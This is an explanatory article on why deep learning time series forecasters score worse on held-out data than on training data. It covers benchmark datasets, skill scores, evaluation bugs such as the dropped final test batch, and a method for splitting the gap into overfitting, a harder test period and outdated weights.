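# Train-test performance gaps in deep learning forecasters: causes and diagnosis

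## What fitted skill and held-out skill measure

Time series forecasting means predicting later values of a quantity from earlier ones, sometimes with the help of other quantities. For example, a forecaster might predict tomorrow's electricity demand from last month's, or next month's flu cases from several winters of weekly counts. For decades, mainly statisticians and econometricians did this work. Machine-learning researchers now also do it with neural networks, which are functions containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights until the network closely reproduces a stretch of past data, and the network then forecasts future values.

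A deep learning forecaster's fitted error is its average error on the historical data used to set its weights, and its held-out error is its average error on data not used to set them. Held-out error is usually larger. The train-test gap is held-out error minus fitted error, with both measured using the same metric, scale and forecasting procedure. Unrelated causes can produce gaps of the same size, so a diagnosis has to begin with how the two errors arise.

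### From one long series to training examples

The examples for a forecaster usually come from one long record, such as the hourly oil temperature of an electricity transformer. Each example has a forecast origin, the last moment whose data the forecaster may use. The L values up to the origin form the input, or look-back window, and the next H values form the target, where H is called the horizon. Moving the origin forward one step gives the next example, so a record of T steps yields T − L − H + 1 examples, and neighbouring examples share L + H − 1 of their L + H values. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes this sliding window as the common first step of nearly all current long-horizon models. Most of these models output all H values at once, which avoids feeding their own predictions back in as inputs.

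A year of hourly data with L = H = 96 gives about 8,500 overlapping examples but only 45 non-overlapping ones.

Many records have several channels, meaning several quantities measured at the same times. A channel-dependent forecaster takes all channels as one input. A channel-independent forecaster applies a shared function to each channel separately, so each channel provides extra training examples for the same weights.

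### Training, stopping and the split in time

Researchers split the record into consecutive training, validation and test periods. They rescale each channel using the mean and standard deviation of its training data, and report errors on that scale. Always predicting the training mean would therefore give a mean squared error of about 1 on the training set, which is a rough reference point for the reported errors.

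Training is gradient descent on squared error. For each batch of training windows, the computer calculates the forecasts, finds the direction in which changing each weight would reduce the average squared error, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. One pass through all the training windows is an epoch. Adam, the usual variant of gradient descent, adapts the step size for each weight separately.

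A large network trained for long enough can fit almost anything, including noise. The common safeguard is early stopping. The researcher measures the error on the validation set after each epoch, ends training when that error has not fallen by more than some small amount for a fixed number of epochs (the "patience"), and keeps the weights with the lowest validation error. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains why this tends to work: networks trained on partly wrong labels fit the correct ones first and the wrong ones only later. It calls early stopping crucial where the target is inherently variable, as nearly every forecasting target is. Because the validation error of the chosen epoch is the lowest of many, it looks slightly too good. The test period provides a final score that this choice has not affected.

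### The public benchmark datasets

Most published comparisons use the same nine datasets.

| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Interval | Steps | Train / validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 12 / 4 / 4 months |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same, at finer resolution | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 12 / 4 / 4 months |
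| Electricity | Consumption of 321 clients | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 70 / 10 / 20% |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 70 / 10 / 20% |
| Weather | Meteorological indicators, Germany, 2020 | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | 70 / 10 / 20% |
| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 | 70 / 10 / 20% |
| ILI | Influenza-like illness in the United States | 7 | 1 week | 966 | 70 / 10 / 20% |

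The ETT files cover July 2016 to July 2018, but the standard split uses only the first twenty months. The ETTm files hold exactly four times as many steps as the hourly versions, so their interval is 15 minutes, not the 5 minutes given in some published tables. Horizons usually run from 96 to 720 steps, with shorter ones for ILI, whose training part is under 700 weeks long.

Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) object in *Seeking SOTA* that strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles dominate these datasets, and that simple linear or classical methods already capture these cycles. A good held-out score on the datasets is therefore weak evidence of skill on series with sudden breaks or changing volatility. Exchange is the exception, since it has no stable period.

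### Error and skill

For a forecast of C channels over H steps, let $e_{c,h}$ be the forecast value minus the true value in channel c at step h. The two standard metrics are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{h} e_{c,h}^{2}}{CH}, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{h} |e_{c,h}|}{CH}.$$

Both are then averages over all windows. An error of 4 counts sixteen times as much as an error of 1 in the MSE but only four times as much in the MAE, so a few days with large errors can dominate the MSE while barely changing the MAE.

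Neither number tells a reader whether a forecast is any good, because some series are easy. The skill score fixes this by comparison with a simple baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{baseline's error}}.$$

A skill score of zero means the forecaster is no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it is worse. The usual baselines need no training. One repeats the last observed value, and another, the seasonal naive forecast, repeats the last observed cycle, such as the previous 24 hours.

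Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a plain linear map from 720 past steps to the next 96. On ETTh1 its held-out MSE was 0.373, against 0.512 for the seasonal naive forecast, so its skill was 1 − 0.373/0.512 = 0.27. On Traffic its MSE was almost the same, 0.385, but the baseline's was 1.217, so the skill was 0.68. On Exchange its MSE was by far the smallest of the three, 0.084, but the skill was slightly negative because repeating the last value had an MSE of 0.081.

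Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, interprets the skill score as the proportion of a perfect forecast's gain over the baseline that the model achieves. For the ETTh1 map, that proportion is 27%. A score of 100% is usually unattainable because most series contain some irreducible error, which remains even in the best possible forecast from the available information. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, teaching material for weather forecasters, also requires the model and baseline to be evaluated on the same data, so fitted skill needs the baseline's error on the training set and held-out skill needs its error on the held-out data.

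### Why the two scores differ

Most people first attribute a train-test gap to overfitting, which means the network has learned features of the training sample, such as noise, that do not recur in new data from the same process. The *Generalization* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with a polynomial. Given enough terms, the curve passes through every training point, whatever the points are, so its zero training error is not evidence that it will predict new data well. Forecasters also overfit. In the experiments of *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced the forecaster PatchTST, models that mixed the channels began to overfit after a few epochs, while channel-independent models kept improving.

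A second possibility is that the training set contains too little independent data. For a fixed model, fewer examples mean more overfitting, and in forecasting the number of examples is easy to overestimate. The 8,500 windows from one year of hourly data cover only one summer and one winter. Their effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information, can be a small fraction of the window count, so a network sized for 8,500 independent examples may be much too large.

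The process itself may also have changed between the training and test periods. This is called distribution shift, and it can hurt even a model that has fitted no noise. It can be covariate shift, where some kinds of input become more or less common, or concept shift, where the same input leads to a different outcome. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists everyday causes, such as a replaced sensor for covariate shift and an outside intervention for concept shift. *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* (Han, Ye and Zhan, 2023) compared each channel's autocorrelation (how strongly a value resembles earlier values at each delay) between the training and test parts of the nine benchmarks. In most datasets, it differed greatly in some channels.

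Linear experiments by Han and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell distribution shift from overfitting by looking at scores. A joint linear map over all channels fitted the training data better than a shared channel-independent map on every dataset, but usually forecast worse. On ETTh2 at horizon 96, the joint map's held-out MSE was 1.520 and the shared map's was 0.319. This pattern is typical of overfitting by the larger model, but Han and colleagues attribute it mainly to shift, because the joint map depends on every channel's autocorrelation separately, while the shared map depends only on the average over channels, which changed less. Both mechanisms probably contribute, and training and held-out scores alone can't show how much of the gap each one causes.

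A test period can also be harder to forecast even when the rules a forecaster could have learned stay the same. If the noise in a series has twice the variance during the test months, the best possible forecast has twice the squared error there, and better training cannot close the resulting gap. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) warn in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that an evaluation from a single forecast origin can reflect patterns peculiar to that period, such as Christmas sales. Rolling-origin evaluation reduces this dependence by repeating the test from successive origins.

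Finally, the two scores may not be comparable, because they may be averages over different windows or on different scales. Ait Yahia and colleagues found an example in the official code of published models. A setting inherited from an older code base drops the last incomplete batch of test windows, so the reported error depends on the batch size. At least five of the repositories they audited still had it switched on in September 2026. This cause is the easiest to check, and a researcher who doesn't check it can spend weeks regularizing a sound model.

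### Why the order of time matters

The usual theory of generalization assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. It applies to a network that recognizes cats if someone shuffles the photographs before setting some aside for testing. A forecaster's test data always come later than its training data, because people will use it to predict the future, so the two sets may not come from the same distribution.

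Shuffling the windows of a time series before splitting them would overstate forecasting skill, because a held-out window would have neighbours in the training set shifted from it by a single step. Hewamalage and colleagues add that random splitting turns forecasting into filling in missing values, since the training data then include future observations. They accept shuffled validation for purely autoregressive models, which use only a fixed number of past values, provided the model's errors show no correlation over time.

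Under a chronological split, the test period can cover a different part of the year from the data used to fit or select the model. The Weather dataset covers only 2020, so its training data end in mid-September and its test period is roughly the last ten weeks of the year. On ETT, the validation months run from about July to October 2017 and the test months from November to February. Early stopping therefore selects weights using data from summer and early autumn, while the test score comes from late autumn and winter. Every train-test gap in forecasting thus includes the effects of any changes over time as well as those of fitting. *Generalization* states that once the distribution may shift, nothing follows about new data without some further assumption.

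### What the size of a gap can tell

Some gap between training and held-out error is normal. The weights are chosen to make the training error small, so it is an optimistic estimate of error on new data. In linear regression, the expected gap can be calculated exactly. With p weights, n independent examples and noise of variance σ², a correctly specified model has an expected training error of σ²(1 − p/n) and an expected error of σ²(1 + p/n) on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. With 96 weights and 1,000 examples, held-out error is about 21% higher than training error, even though the model is correctly specified and the data-generating process hasn't changed. Deep networks have no equally simple formula, and the textbook notes that the best predictive models often do far better on their training data than on held-out data.

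A forecaster can have almost no gap and still have no useful skill, as when it always outputs the training mean of a stationary series. This is called underfitting, where both errors are high and close together because the model is too simple for the pattern. A small gap also does not rule out overfitting. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh define a model as overfitting if some other model has a higher training error and a lower test error, which can be true even when the first model's two errors are nearly equal. A negative gap often just means that the test months were easier to predict than the training months, but it can also mean that test information leaked into training.

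A forecaster with a fitted skill of 0.60 and a held-out skill of 0.30 is better to use than one with 0.12 and 0.11 on the same series, even though it loses half its skill on held-out data. Its gap is a reason to look for improvements, since some of the missing 0.30 may be recoverable, but a change that closes the gap by making the fit worse and leaves held-out skill at 0.30 does not improve the forecasts.

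## Checking that the two scores can be compared

Training software usually prints a training loss and a validation error after each epoch, but the difference between them is not a reliable measure of the train-test gap because ordinary training code computes the two numbers in different ways. A diagnosis should therefore start by ignoring the logged loss and recomputing the fitted error. The researcher loads the weights that produced the test score, switches the network to its forecasting mode, and runs one evaluation function over both the training windows and the test windows. This takes a single pass through the training data and makes the two numbers measure the same thing, though it does not correct for any earlier tuning on the test score.

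### What a training loss contains

The logged training loss for an epoch is an average over batches, and the weights change after every batch. If the training error falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.40 during an epoch, the log will show about 0.50. With a validation error of 0.45 at the end of the epoch, the gap calculated from the log is about −0.05, while the real gap is +0.05. Early stopping can bias the comparison the other way. With a patience of five epochs, the last logged training loss comes from weights trained for five more epochs than the ones the researcher keeps, so it is usually too low.

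Dropout also raises the logged loss. During training, it sets a random fraction p of a layer's inputs to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which discourages the network from relying on any single input. During forecasting it does nothing. For a linear layer with weights $w_i$ and inputs $x_i$, dropout leaves the average forecast unchanged but adds

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

to the expected squared error. If p is 0.2 and the forecast simply copies a last value of 1, the extra error is 0.25. If the forecast averages ten past values, all equal to 1, the extra error is only 0.025. A training loss above the validation error is often just a sign of dropout.

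Many training losses also include a penalty, such as a multiple of the sum of squared weights, that the test error does not include. TimeBase, one of the small forecasters that Ait Yahia and colleagues examined, adds a penalty that pushes its learned components to be distinct.

A loss can also cover the wrong time steps. *NanoForecast v0.5* (2026) reports this fault in the training code for an earlier version of the forecaster. The code computed the loss over an output as long as the whole input context instead of only the first H steps, so much of the loss measured how well the model predicted history it had already seen. Training still converged and the log looked normal, but the forecasts were less accurate.

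### Scales, horizons and averages

The training and test scores should be computed in the same units, using the mean and standard deviation of the training data for both. Refitting the scaler on the test period would divide the squared test errors by a different variance. If a channel's standard deviation in the training data is 8 degrees, a standardized MSE of 0.25 is 16 squared degrees in the original units.

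Instance normalization can cause a less visible mismatch between training loss and test error. Forecasters that use it subtract each input window's mean and divide by its standard deviation before prediction, then reverse both steps afterwards. Computing the training loss before the reversal divides each window's squared error by that window's variance, so volatile windows count for less in the training loss than in the test error.

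Errors also depend strongly on the horizon. When the horizon grew from 96 to 720 steps, the held-out MSE of Ait Yahia and colleagues' plain linear map rose from 0.373 to 0.434 on ETTh1 and from 0.084 to 0.916 on Exchange. Papers often publish the average over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, which is not comparable with a training error at 96 steps. Saqur and colleagues point out that even at one horizon, two models can have the same MSE although one is accurate early and deteriorates quickly while the other is equally accurate throughout. Listing the error at each step ahead, for both the training and test periods, avoids the problem.

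When there are several series, averaging their skill scores can give a different result from pooling their errors first. Suppose a model has an error of 0.20 on one series, where the baseline's is 0.40, and 1.80 on another, where the baseline's is 1.60. Its skill scores are 0.50 and −0.125, with a mean of 0.19. The errors sum to 2.00 for both the model and the baseline, so the pooled skill is zero. If someone reports fitted skill as a mean over series and held-out skill as a pooled figure, a forecaster that has not deteriorated can appear to have lost all its skill.

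Saqur and colleagues warn that pooled errors on Traffic and Electricity give most weight to the channels with the largest values, which is true when errors are measured in the original units. Under the standard protocol, which standardizes every channel, the warning applies mainly to channels whose spread has grown since the training period.

### One-step training and multi-step testing

Some forecasters predict one step at a time. During training, the network predicts each step from the true values of the past steps, a method called teacher forcing. In real use, the values after the forecast origin are unknown, so the network uses its own forecast for the first step as an input for the second, and so on to step H. A one-step training error and an H-step test error therefore measure performance on different tasks.

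The size of the difference is easy to calculate for a simple autoregressive series, in which each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise of variance σ²:

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

A forecaster that knows φ exactly has a one-step error of σ². When it feeds its forecasts back in, its forecast for h steps ahead is $\varphi^h x_t$. The true value differs from this by the noise that has arrived since the origin, with older noise shrunk by repeated multiplication by φ. The expected squared error is

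$$\sigma^2\left(1+\varphi^2+\dots+\varphi^{2(h-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

With φ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.19, the series has a variance of 1 and the error at h steps is 1 − 0.81^h. The table also gives the error of a forecaster that has learned 0.95 instead of 0.9.

| Steps ahead | Error with the correct coefficient, 0.9 | Error with coefficient 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.193 |
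| 2 | 0.344 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.651 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 0.878 | 0.941 |
| 24 | 0.994 | 1.039 |

The correct forecaster's average error over 24 steps is 0.82, more than four times its one-step error, even though it has fitted no noise, the process has not changed, and no other forecaster could do better. Its 24-step error on the training data is also 0.82, so the train-test gap is zero when both errors are measured over 24 steps.

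The right-hand column also includes what people usually mean by error accumulation. The wrong coefficient adds only 0.0025 to the error at one step, too little to notice in a training log. At ten steps it adds 0.063, 25 times as much and about half of the small advantage that the best forecast still has over predicting the mean. At 24 steps the forecaster is worse than predicting the mean. A nonlinear network's error can grow further because its forecasts are smoother than real data, so after a few steps its inputs are unlike those used in training.

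Overfitting and error accumulation can be told apart, although Saqur and colleagues list them together as one weakness of Transformers. Error accumulation also appears on the training data when the forecaster feeds its own predictions back in as inputs, whereas overfitting makes the held-out error higher than the training error when both sets are forecast the same way. Models that output all H values at once don't reuse their predictions as inputs, but their errors still grow with the horizon because new noise enters the series at every step.

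### The dropped test batch

The setting that drops the last incomplete batch of test windows comes from the code released with Informer, an influential Transformer forecaster from 2021. Many later projects copied that code. The developers of FITS, a small frequency-based forecaster, documented this fault, as did Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *TFB*, a benchmark of 14 multivariate methods on 25 datasets.

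Discarding the last incomplete batch can remove a substantial share of the test windows on small datasets. The ETTh2 test period has 2,880 hours, which gives 2,545 windows at a horizon of 336. With a batch size of 256, nine full batches hold 2,304 windows, and the code discards the other 241, or 9.5%. Test windows stay in time order, so the discarded ones always have the latest forecast origins, here the last ten days. Two models evaluated with different batch sizes therefore have scores from different sets of test windows.

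Ait Yahia and colleagues checked which repositories still contain the fault but did not measure its effect, and they refer readers to the corrected results in *SparseTSF* (2024). That paper introduced a forecaster with under 1,000 weights and printed its errors both before and after the correction:

| Dataset | H = 96 | H = 192 | H = 336 | H = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.359 → 0.362 | 0.397 → 0.403 | 0.404 → 0.434 | 0.417 → 0.426 |
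| ETTh2 | 0.267 → 0.294 | 0.314 → 0.339 | 0.312 → 0.359 | 0.370 → 0.383 |
| Electricity | 0.138 → 0.138 | 0.146 → 0.151 | 0.164 → 0.166 | 0.203 → 0.205 |
| Traffic | 0.382 → 0.389 | 0.388 → 0.398 | 0.402 → 0.411 | 0.445 → 0.448 |

The largest change is 15%, on ETTh2 at 336 steps. If the restored windows account for the whole change, their average error was about 0.81, compared with 0.31 for the other windows. Saqur and colleagues later ran SparseTSF themselves on ETTh1 and ETTh2, and all eight of their errors are within 0.003 of the corrected ones.

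The correction also changed the ranking. SparseTSF originally had the lowest error in its comparison at all four horizons on ETTh2, but after the correction FITS was ahead at all four. Some of that reversal may come from rerunning FITS with different settings, but margins of 0.004 to 0.019 were too small to rely on when the fault alone could change a score by 0.047.

The five repositories that still discarded the batch in September 2026 were those of FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. The xPatch developers deliberately keep the fault to match published baselines, and they point readers to separate results without it. S-Mamba has the same setting but discards no windows because it tests them one at a time.

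Keeping the last batch can also distort the test score. *XCTFormer* (2026) notes that an unweighted average of the batch means gives a small final batch too much influence, and that many older works discarded the batch to avoid this. At a horizon of 96, ETTh1 has 2,785 test windows, which make 87 batches of 32 with one window left over. An unweighted average of the 88 batch means gives that one window 32 times the weight of any other. Summing the squared errors over all windows and dividing once at the end avoids the problem.

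Discarding the latest windows usually makes the train-test gap look smaller than it is. It removes the part of the test period furthest from the training data, which lowers the measured test error if errors rise with time.

### The same baselines in both periods

Even when both scores are computed the same way, one period may be harder to forecast than the other. Simple baselines measure this difference. The last-value forecast and the seasonal repeat have no weights to fit, so a change in their error between periods can only come from the data. A linear model has weights and can have a gap of its own, but it shows how much a modest amount of learning can achieve. Even a very small linear model can be enough. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, Ait Yahia and colleagues matched their full linear map with one that reuses the same 120 weights for every hour of the day.

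The following figures are invented. Each error is an MSE, and the skill score in brackets is relative to the seasonal repeat.

| Forecaster | Case A, training | Case A, test | Case B, training | Case B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal repeat | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Linear model | 0.24 (0.40) | 0.48 (0.40) | 0.36 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.40) |
| Network | 0.20 (0.50) | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.24 (0.04) |

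In case A, the errors of the network and the other two forecasters all double, and the network's skill stays at 0.50. The most likely explanation is that the test period is harder to forecast, perhaps because its irreducible error is higher. The network's error alone could be mistaken for a sign of severe overfitting, but stronger regularization would probably not help.

In case B, the network's test error is lower than its fitted error, but this negative gap hides a loss of skill. The test months were calm, and repeating the previous cycle was almost as accurate as the network. The linear model kept its skill of 0.40 over the same months, so the network had lost nearly all of its skill while the series was still predictable.

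Some standard metrics that resemble skill scores would not show this. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's error by the error of a seasonal repeat on the training data, even when the model is scored on the test period. In case A, the equivalent ratio for squared errors would rise from 0.5 to 1.0, as if the network had become much worse relative to the baseline. Standardized MSE has the same limitation because it is scaled by the variance of the training data.

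A skill score also depends on the baseline performing as it normally does. If the test period is full of public holidays, the seasonal repeat will do badly, and the network's skill will appear to rise even if its forecasts are no better. It is safer to compute skill against several baselines and see whether the scores agree.

### Strongly periodic benchmarks and weak baselines

On a series with a strong daily cycle, almost any trained model beats a crude baseline. *SparseTSF* reports a corrected MSE of 0.366 for PatchTST on Traffic at 96 steps. That is a skill of 0.70 relative to the seasonal repeat that Ait Yahia and colleagues tested (1.217), but only 0.05 relative to their plain linear map (0.385). Even the seasonal repeat was weak here, because it repeated the last day and ignored Traffic's weekly cycle, so it forecast Monday's rush hour from Sunday.

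Saqur and colleagues argue that this has produced an illusion of progress across the field. Their main evidence is a table of errors on the four ETT datasets. Plain autoregression, a classical method that predicts each value from a weighted sum of recent ones, had a lower MSE than TimeMixer++, a network from 2025, in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and horizon. They want every deep learning paper to include tuned classical baselines, and want datasets with structural breaks and changing volatility to replace or supplement the current ones.

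Autoregression's advantage over the networks is smaller than it looks. Saqur and colleagues copied most of the networks' scores from other papers, and scores for the same model vary widely. Their table gives PatchTST an MSE of 0.460 on ETTh1 at 96 steps, while its corrected score in *SparseTSF* is 0.385. Autoregression scores 0.358, so the correction shrinks its lead from 0.102 to 0.027. On ETTh2 the two models are within 0.006 of each other at every horizon. Differences in look-back window may explain part of the variation in scores. Ait Yahia and colleagues calculated that extending the window from 96 to 720 steps cut one linear model's error on Traffic from 0.486 to 0.406, and they note that this effect is often larger than the difference between competing models. Tiny Time Mixers, a small pretrained network, beat autoregression at all four horizons on ETTm1, by 1% to 8%.

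Saqur and colleagues also say that the cycles in the ETT data are nearly the same in the training and test periods, which would make a small train-test gap on these datasets unsurprising. Their autocorrelation plots only partly support this. For ETTh1, the main period marked in the plots is the same before and after the split in only three of the seven channels. Han and colleagues also found large changes in some channels.

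Saqur and colleagues print the NeurIPS 2025 reviews of their paper in an appendix. Two of the three reviewers recommended acceptance, but the conference rejected the paper. The area chair objected that many of the concerns were already familiar and that the paper passed over recent large benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval, which the published version now recommends. One reviewer noted that classical methods have limits when there are many channels or useful outside inputs. Some evidence supports this objection. Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce a comparison on Traffic, which has 862 channels, compared with seven in the ETT datasets. With the same look-back window for every model, the nonlinear PhaseFormer had an average MSE of 0.386, and three small linear models had between 0.410 and 0.418. PhaseFormer's developers ran that comparison, so it is not neutral evidence either.

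Other recent work agrees that published rankings are fragile but explains it differently. Brigato and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tested eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks, and found that slight changes to the set-up or the metric undermined the belief that new models are advancing the field. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, argue that besides making evaluation mistakes, researchers overlook basic design choices and how they interact. According to *It's TIME* (2026), the nine datasets became popular because they were the first standard set for long horizons, moderate in size and easy to use, and criticism of them has since led to many new benchmarks.

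For someone diagnosing a single forecaster, the dispute matters mainly for the choice of baseline. On periodic data, the baselines should include at least a forecast that repeats the correct cycle and a linear model or autoregression. A network that beats only a forecast repeating the last value may have learned nothing more than the daily pattern.

### Checklist

1. Load the weights that produced the test score, switch off dropout, and run the same evaluation code over every training window and every test window.
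2. Compute plain error on the H forecast steps only, without penalty terms and after restoring any instance normalization.
3. Scale both periods with the training mean and standard deviation.
4. If the model feeds its forecasts back in during testing, make it do so on the training data as well, and list the errors by number of steps ahead.
5. Count the test windows. If the look-back window may reach into earlier data, a test period of T steps should give T − H + 1 of them.
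6. Average over windows and series in the same order for both scores.
7. Compute the last value, the seasonal repeat and a linear model on the same windows, and compare skill as well as error.

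## Splitting the gap into parts

Once the fitted error and the test error are comparable, two more measurements can show where the gap between them comes from. The first is the network's error on stretches of the training period that it did not train on. The second requires a test-period refit, which is another network of the same kind trained on the test period itself. The refit can't be used for real forecasts because it learns from data that would not yet exist when the forecast is due. Its only purpose is to show how well this kind of network can predict the test period after seeing similar data.

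### Four errors and three differences

All four errors use the same metric, scale and horizon.

| Error | What the network trains on | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| a: fitted error | The training period, except for some held-out blocks | The same data |
| b: held-out error inside the training period | As for a | The held-out blocks |
| c: test error | As for a | The later test period |
| d: error of the test-period refit | Part of the test period | The rest of the test period |

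The researcher computes a, b and c from a single trained network. To compute d, the researcher divides the test period into perhaps five blocks, each an unbroken stretch of time such as three weeks, then trains a new network on four blocks, forecasts the fifth, and repeats this until every block has been forecast. The new networks use the same architecture and training settings as the original, and a margin around each scored block keeps its values out of the training windows. If the margins remove some test windows from d, the researcher should remove the same windows from c.

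The train-test gap is then the sum of three differences:

$$c-a=(b-a)+(d-b)+(c-d).$$

Because b and d cancel, this holds for any four numbers. With the invented values a = 0.20, b = 0.27, d = 0.38 and c = 0.45, the gap of 0.25 splits into 0.07 + 0.11 + 0.07.

The first 0.07, b − a, is how much less accurately the network forecasts unseen weeks than training weeks from the same months. Earlier stopping, stronger regularization, fewer weights or more data may reduce it, but probably not to zero. In linear regression, half of b − a arises because fitting pushes the training error below the noise level, and only the other half is avoidable. If the same were true of this network, perfect regularization would lower its held-out error by about 0.035.

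The difference d − b, 0.11, is the change in difficulty. Even networks trained on the test period forecast it less accurately than the original network forecast held-out parts of its own period. More regularization or more frequent retraining would not reduce this part of the gap. New inputs, such as a holiday calendar, might reduce it, and otherwise the sensible response is to state wider uncertainty around the forecasts. Simple baselines provide a check. Since d is 41% higher than b, the seasonal repeat's error should have risen by a similar proportion between the two sets of windows. The difference d − b only estimates the change in irreducible error, which researchers can separate exactly only in synthetic data.

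The last 0.07, c − d, is the extra error from continuing to use the old model. Retraining on recent data, giving recent data more weight, or normalizing each input window may reduce it, depending on whether the inputs changed or their relationship to future values did.

Three more invented forecasters have the same fitted error, test error and gap, but need different treatment.

| Case | a | b | d | c | b − a | d − b | c − d |
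|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted network | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harder test period | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Outdated network | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

### The same split in a linear model

For linear regression, theory gives the three parts directly. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, studied when an economic model's out-of-sample error is significantly larger than its in-sample error. In their simplest case, a forecaster fits k weights by least squares to m independent examples with noise variance σ². Between the two periods the noise variance rises by Δ and the true weights move by a vector δ. Without the scaling factors that they use for large-sample theory, the expected gap is

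$$2\sigma^2\frac{k}{m}+\Delta+\delta^\top J\,\delta,$$

where J is the matrix of average products of the inputs. (The 2005 draft prints a factor of one half before the last term, but direct calculation with squared error gives a factor of one.) The terms are overfitting, a noisier test period and outdated weights, and they match b − a, d − b and c − d almost exactly if the refit has as many examples as the original model.

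For example, suppose the noise variance σ² is 1 and a model with 10 weights is fit to 200 examples. Overfitting adds 0.10 to the gap. If the noise variance rises to 1.30, the gap grows by 0.30. If the weight on one input of variance 1 also falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the gap grows by another 0.5² = 0.25. The total gap is 0.65, and overfitting accounts for less than a sixth of it.

Giacomini and Rossi point out that a significant gap does not alone mean the forecaster should change the model. With a symmetric measure such as squared error, the best single-number forecast does not depend on the noise variance, so a noisier period calls for a wider interval around the same forecast. Their test compares only the fitted error with the later error, so it cannot distinguish a noisier period from outdated weights, whereas the refit can.

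### Why the refit belongs in the test period

Treating the whole difference between b and c as the effect of distribution shift is a common shortcut, but it can overstate that effect when the new test data are harder for any model. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of image, text and other datasets for studying such shifts, gives an example from agriculture. A model learns to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields, and researchers test it on North American ones. Heads are harder to detect where the wheat grows more densely. If the North American fields are denser, accuracy there will be lower even for a model trained on North American photographs.

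*WILDS* therefore favors fixing the test data and changing the training data. When some North American photographs replaced European ones in the training set, average accuracy on the North American test photographs rose from 49.6% to 63.3%. The difficulty of the test photographs cannot account for these 13.7 points of the gap, because training on similar photographs recovered them. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark whose data change over the years, made the same comparison and found that, in every task, models trained on all years did much better on the later years than models trained only on earlier ones.

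A harder test set can also be the main cause of the gap. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, rather than that models had become tuned to the old test sets through years of reuse. Their evidence was that models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, by larger margins.

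The three-way split can be made finer. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced a method that divides a drop in performance into parts attributed to harder examples of familiar kinds, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and examples that were rare or absent in training.

### Where the reading fails

The most common problem with the refit is too little data. On ETTh1, the original network has 8,640 hours of training data, while each of five refits has at most 2,304. A network trained on less data usually forecasts worse, which raises d. This makes the test period look harder than it is and the error added by carrying the old model forward look smaller than it is.

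For example, take the case of a linear model with 24 weights and noise variance 1, with 2,000 independent examples in the training period and 240 for the refit. If nothing changes between the periods, b and c are both about 1.01 and d is about 1.10. The split then gives an increase in difficulty of 0.09 and a loss from carrying the model forward of −0.09, though both should be 0.

A control refit removes most of this bias. The researcher takes a stretch of the training period as long as the test period, trains on blocks of it in the same way, and calls the held-out error b′. Since b′ and d come from equal amounts of data, d − b′ is a fairer measure of the change in difficulty. The extra error from training on less data, b′ − b, is then counted in the loss from carrying the model forward. If b′ were 0.31 in the first invented example, the change in difficulty would fall from 0.11 to 0.07 and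 the loss from carrying the model forward would rise from 0.07 to 0.11. Several control stretches from different seasons are better than one, because b′ can vary with the time of year.

None of the datasets in *WILDS* had enough test data to train a full-sized model, so *WILDS* mixed test-period examples into the training set and removed an equal number of old examples. For a forecaster, this would mean training on most of the training period plus every test block except the one being forecast. This method has its own bias, because a single model must fit both periods, and its error may be higher than that of a model with enough data from the test period alone. If the model trained on the mixed data does no better than the original network, either the test period is hard or this kind of network can't fit both periods at once.

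Scoring the refit on its own training data causes the opposite bias. It makes d a training error, which is too low, so the test period looks easier and the old model more outdated than they are.

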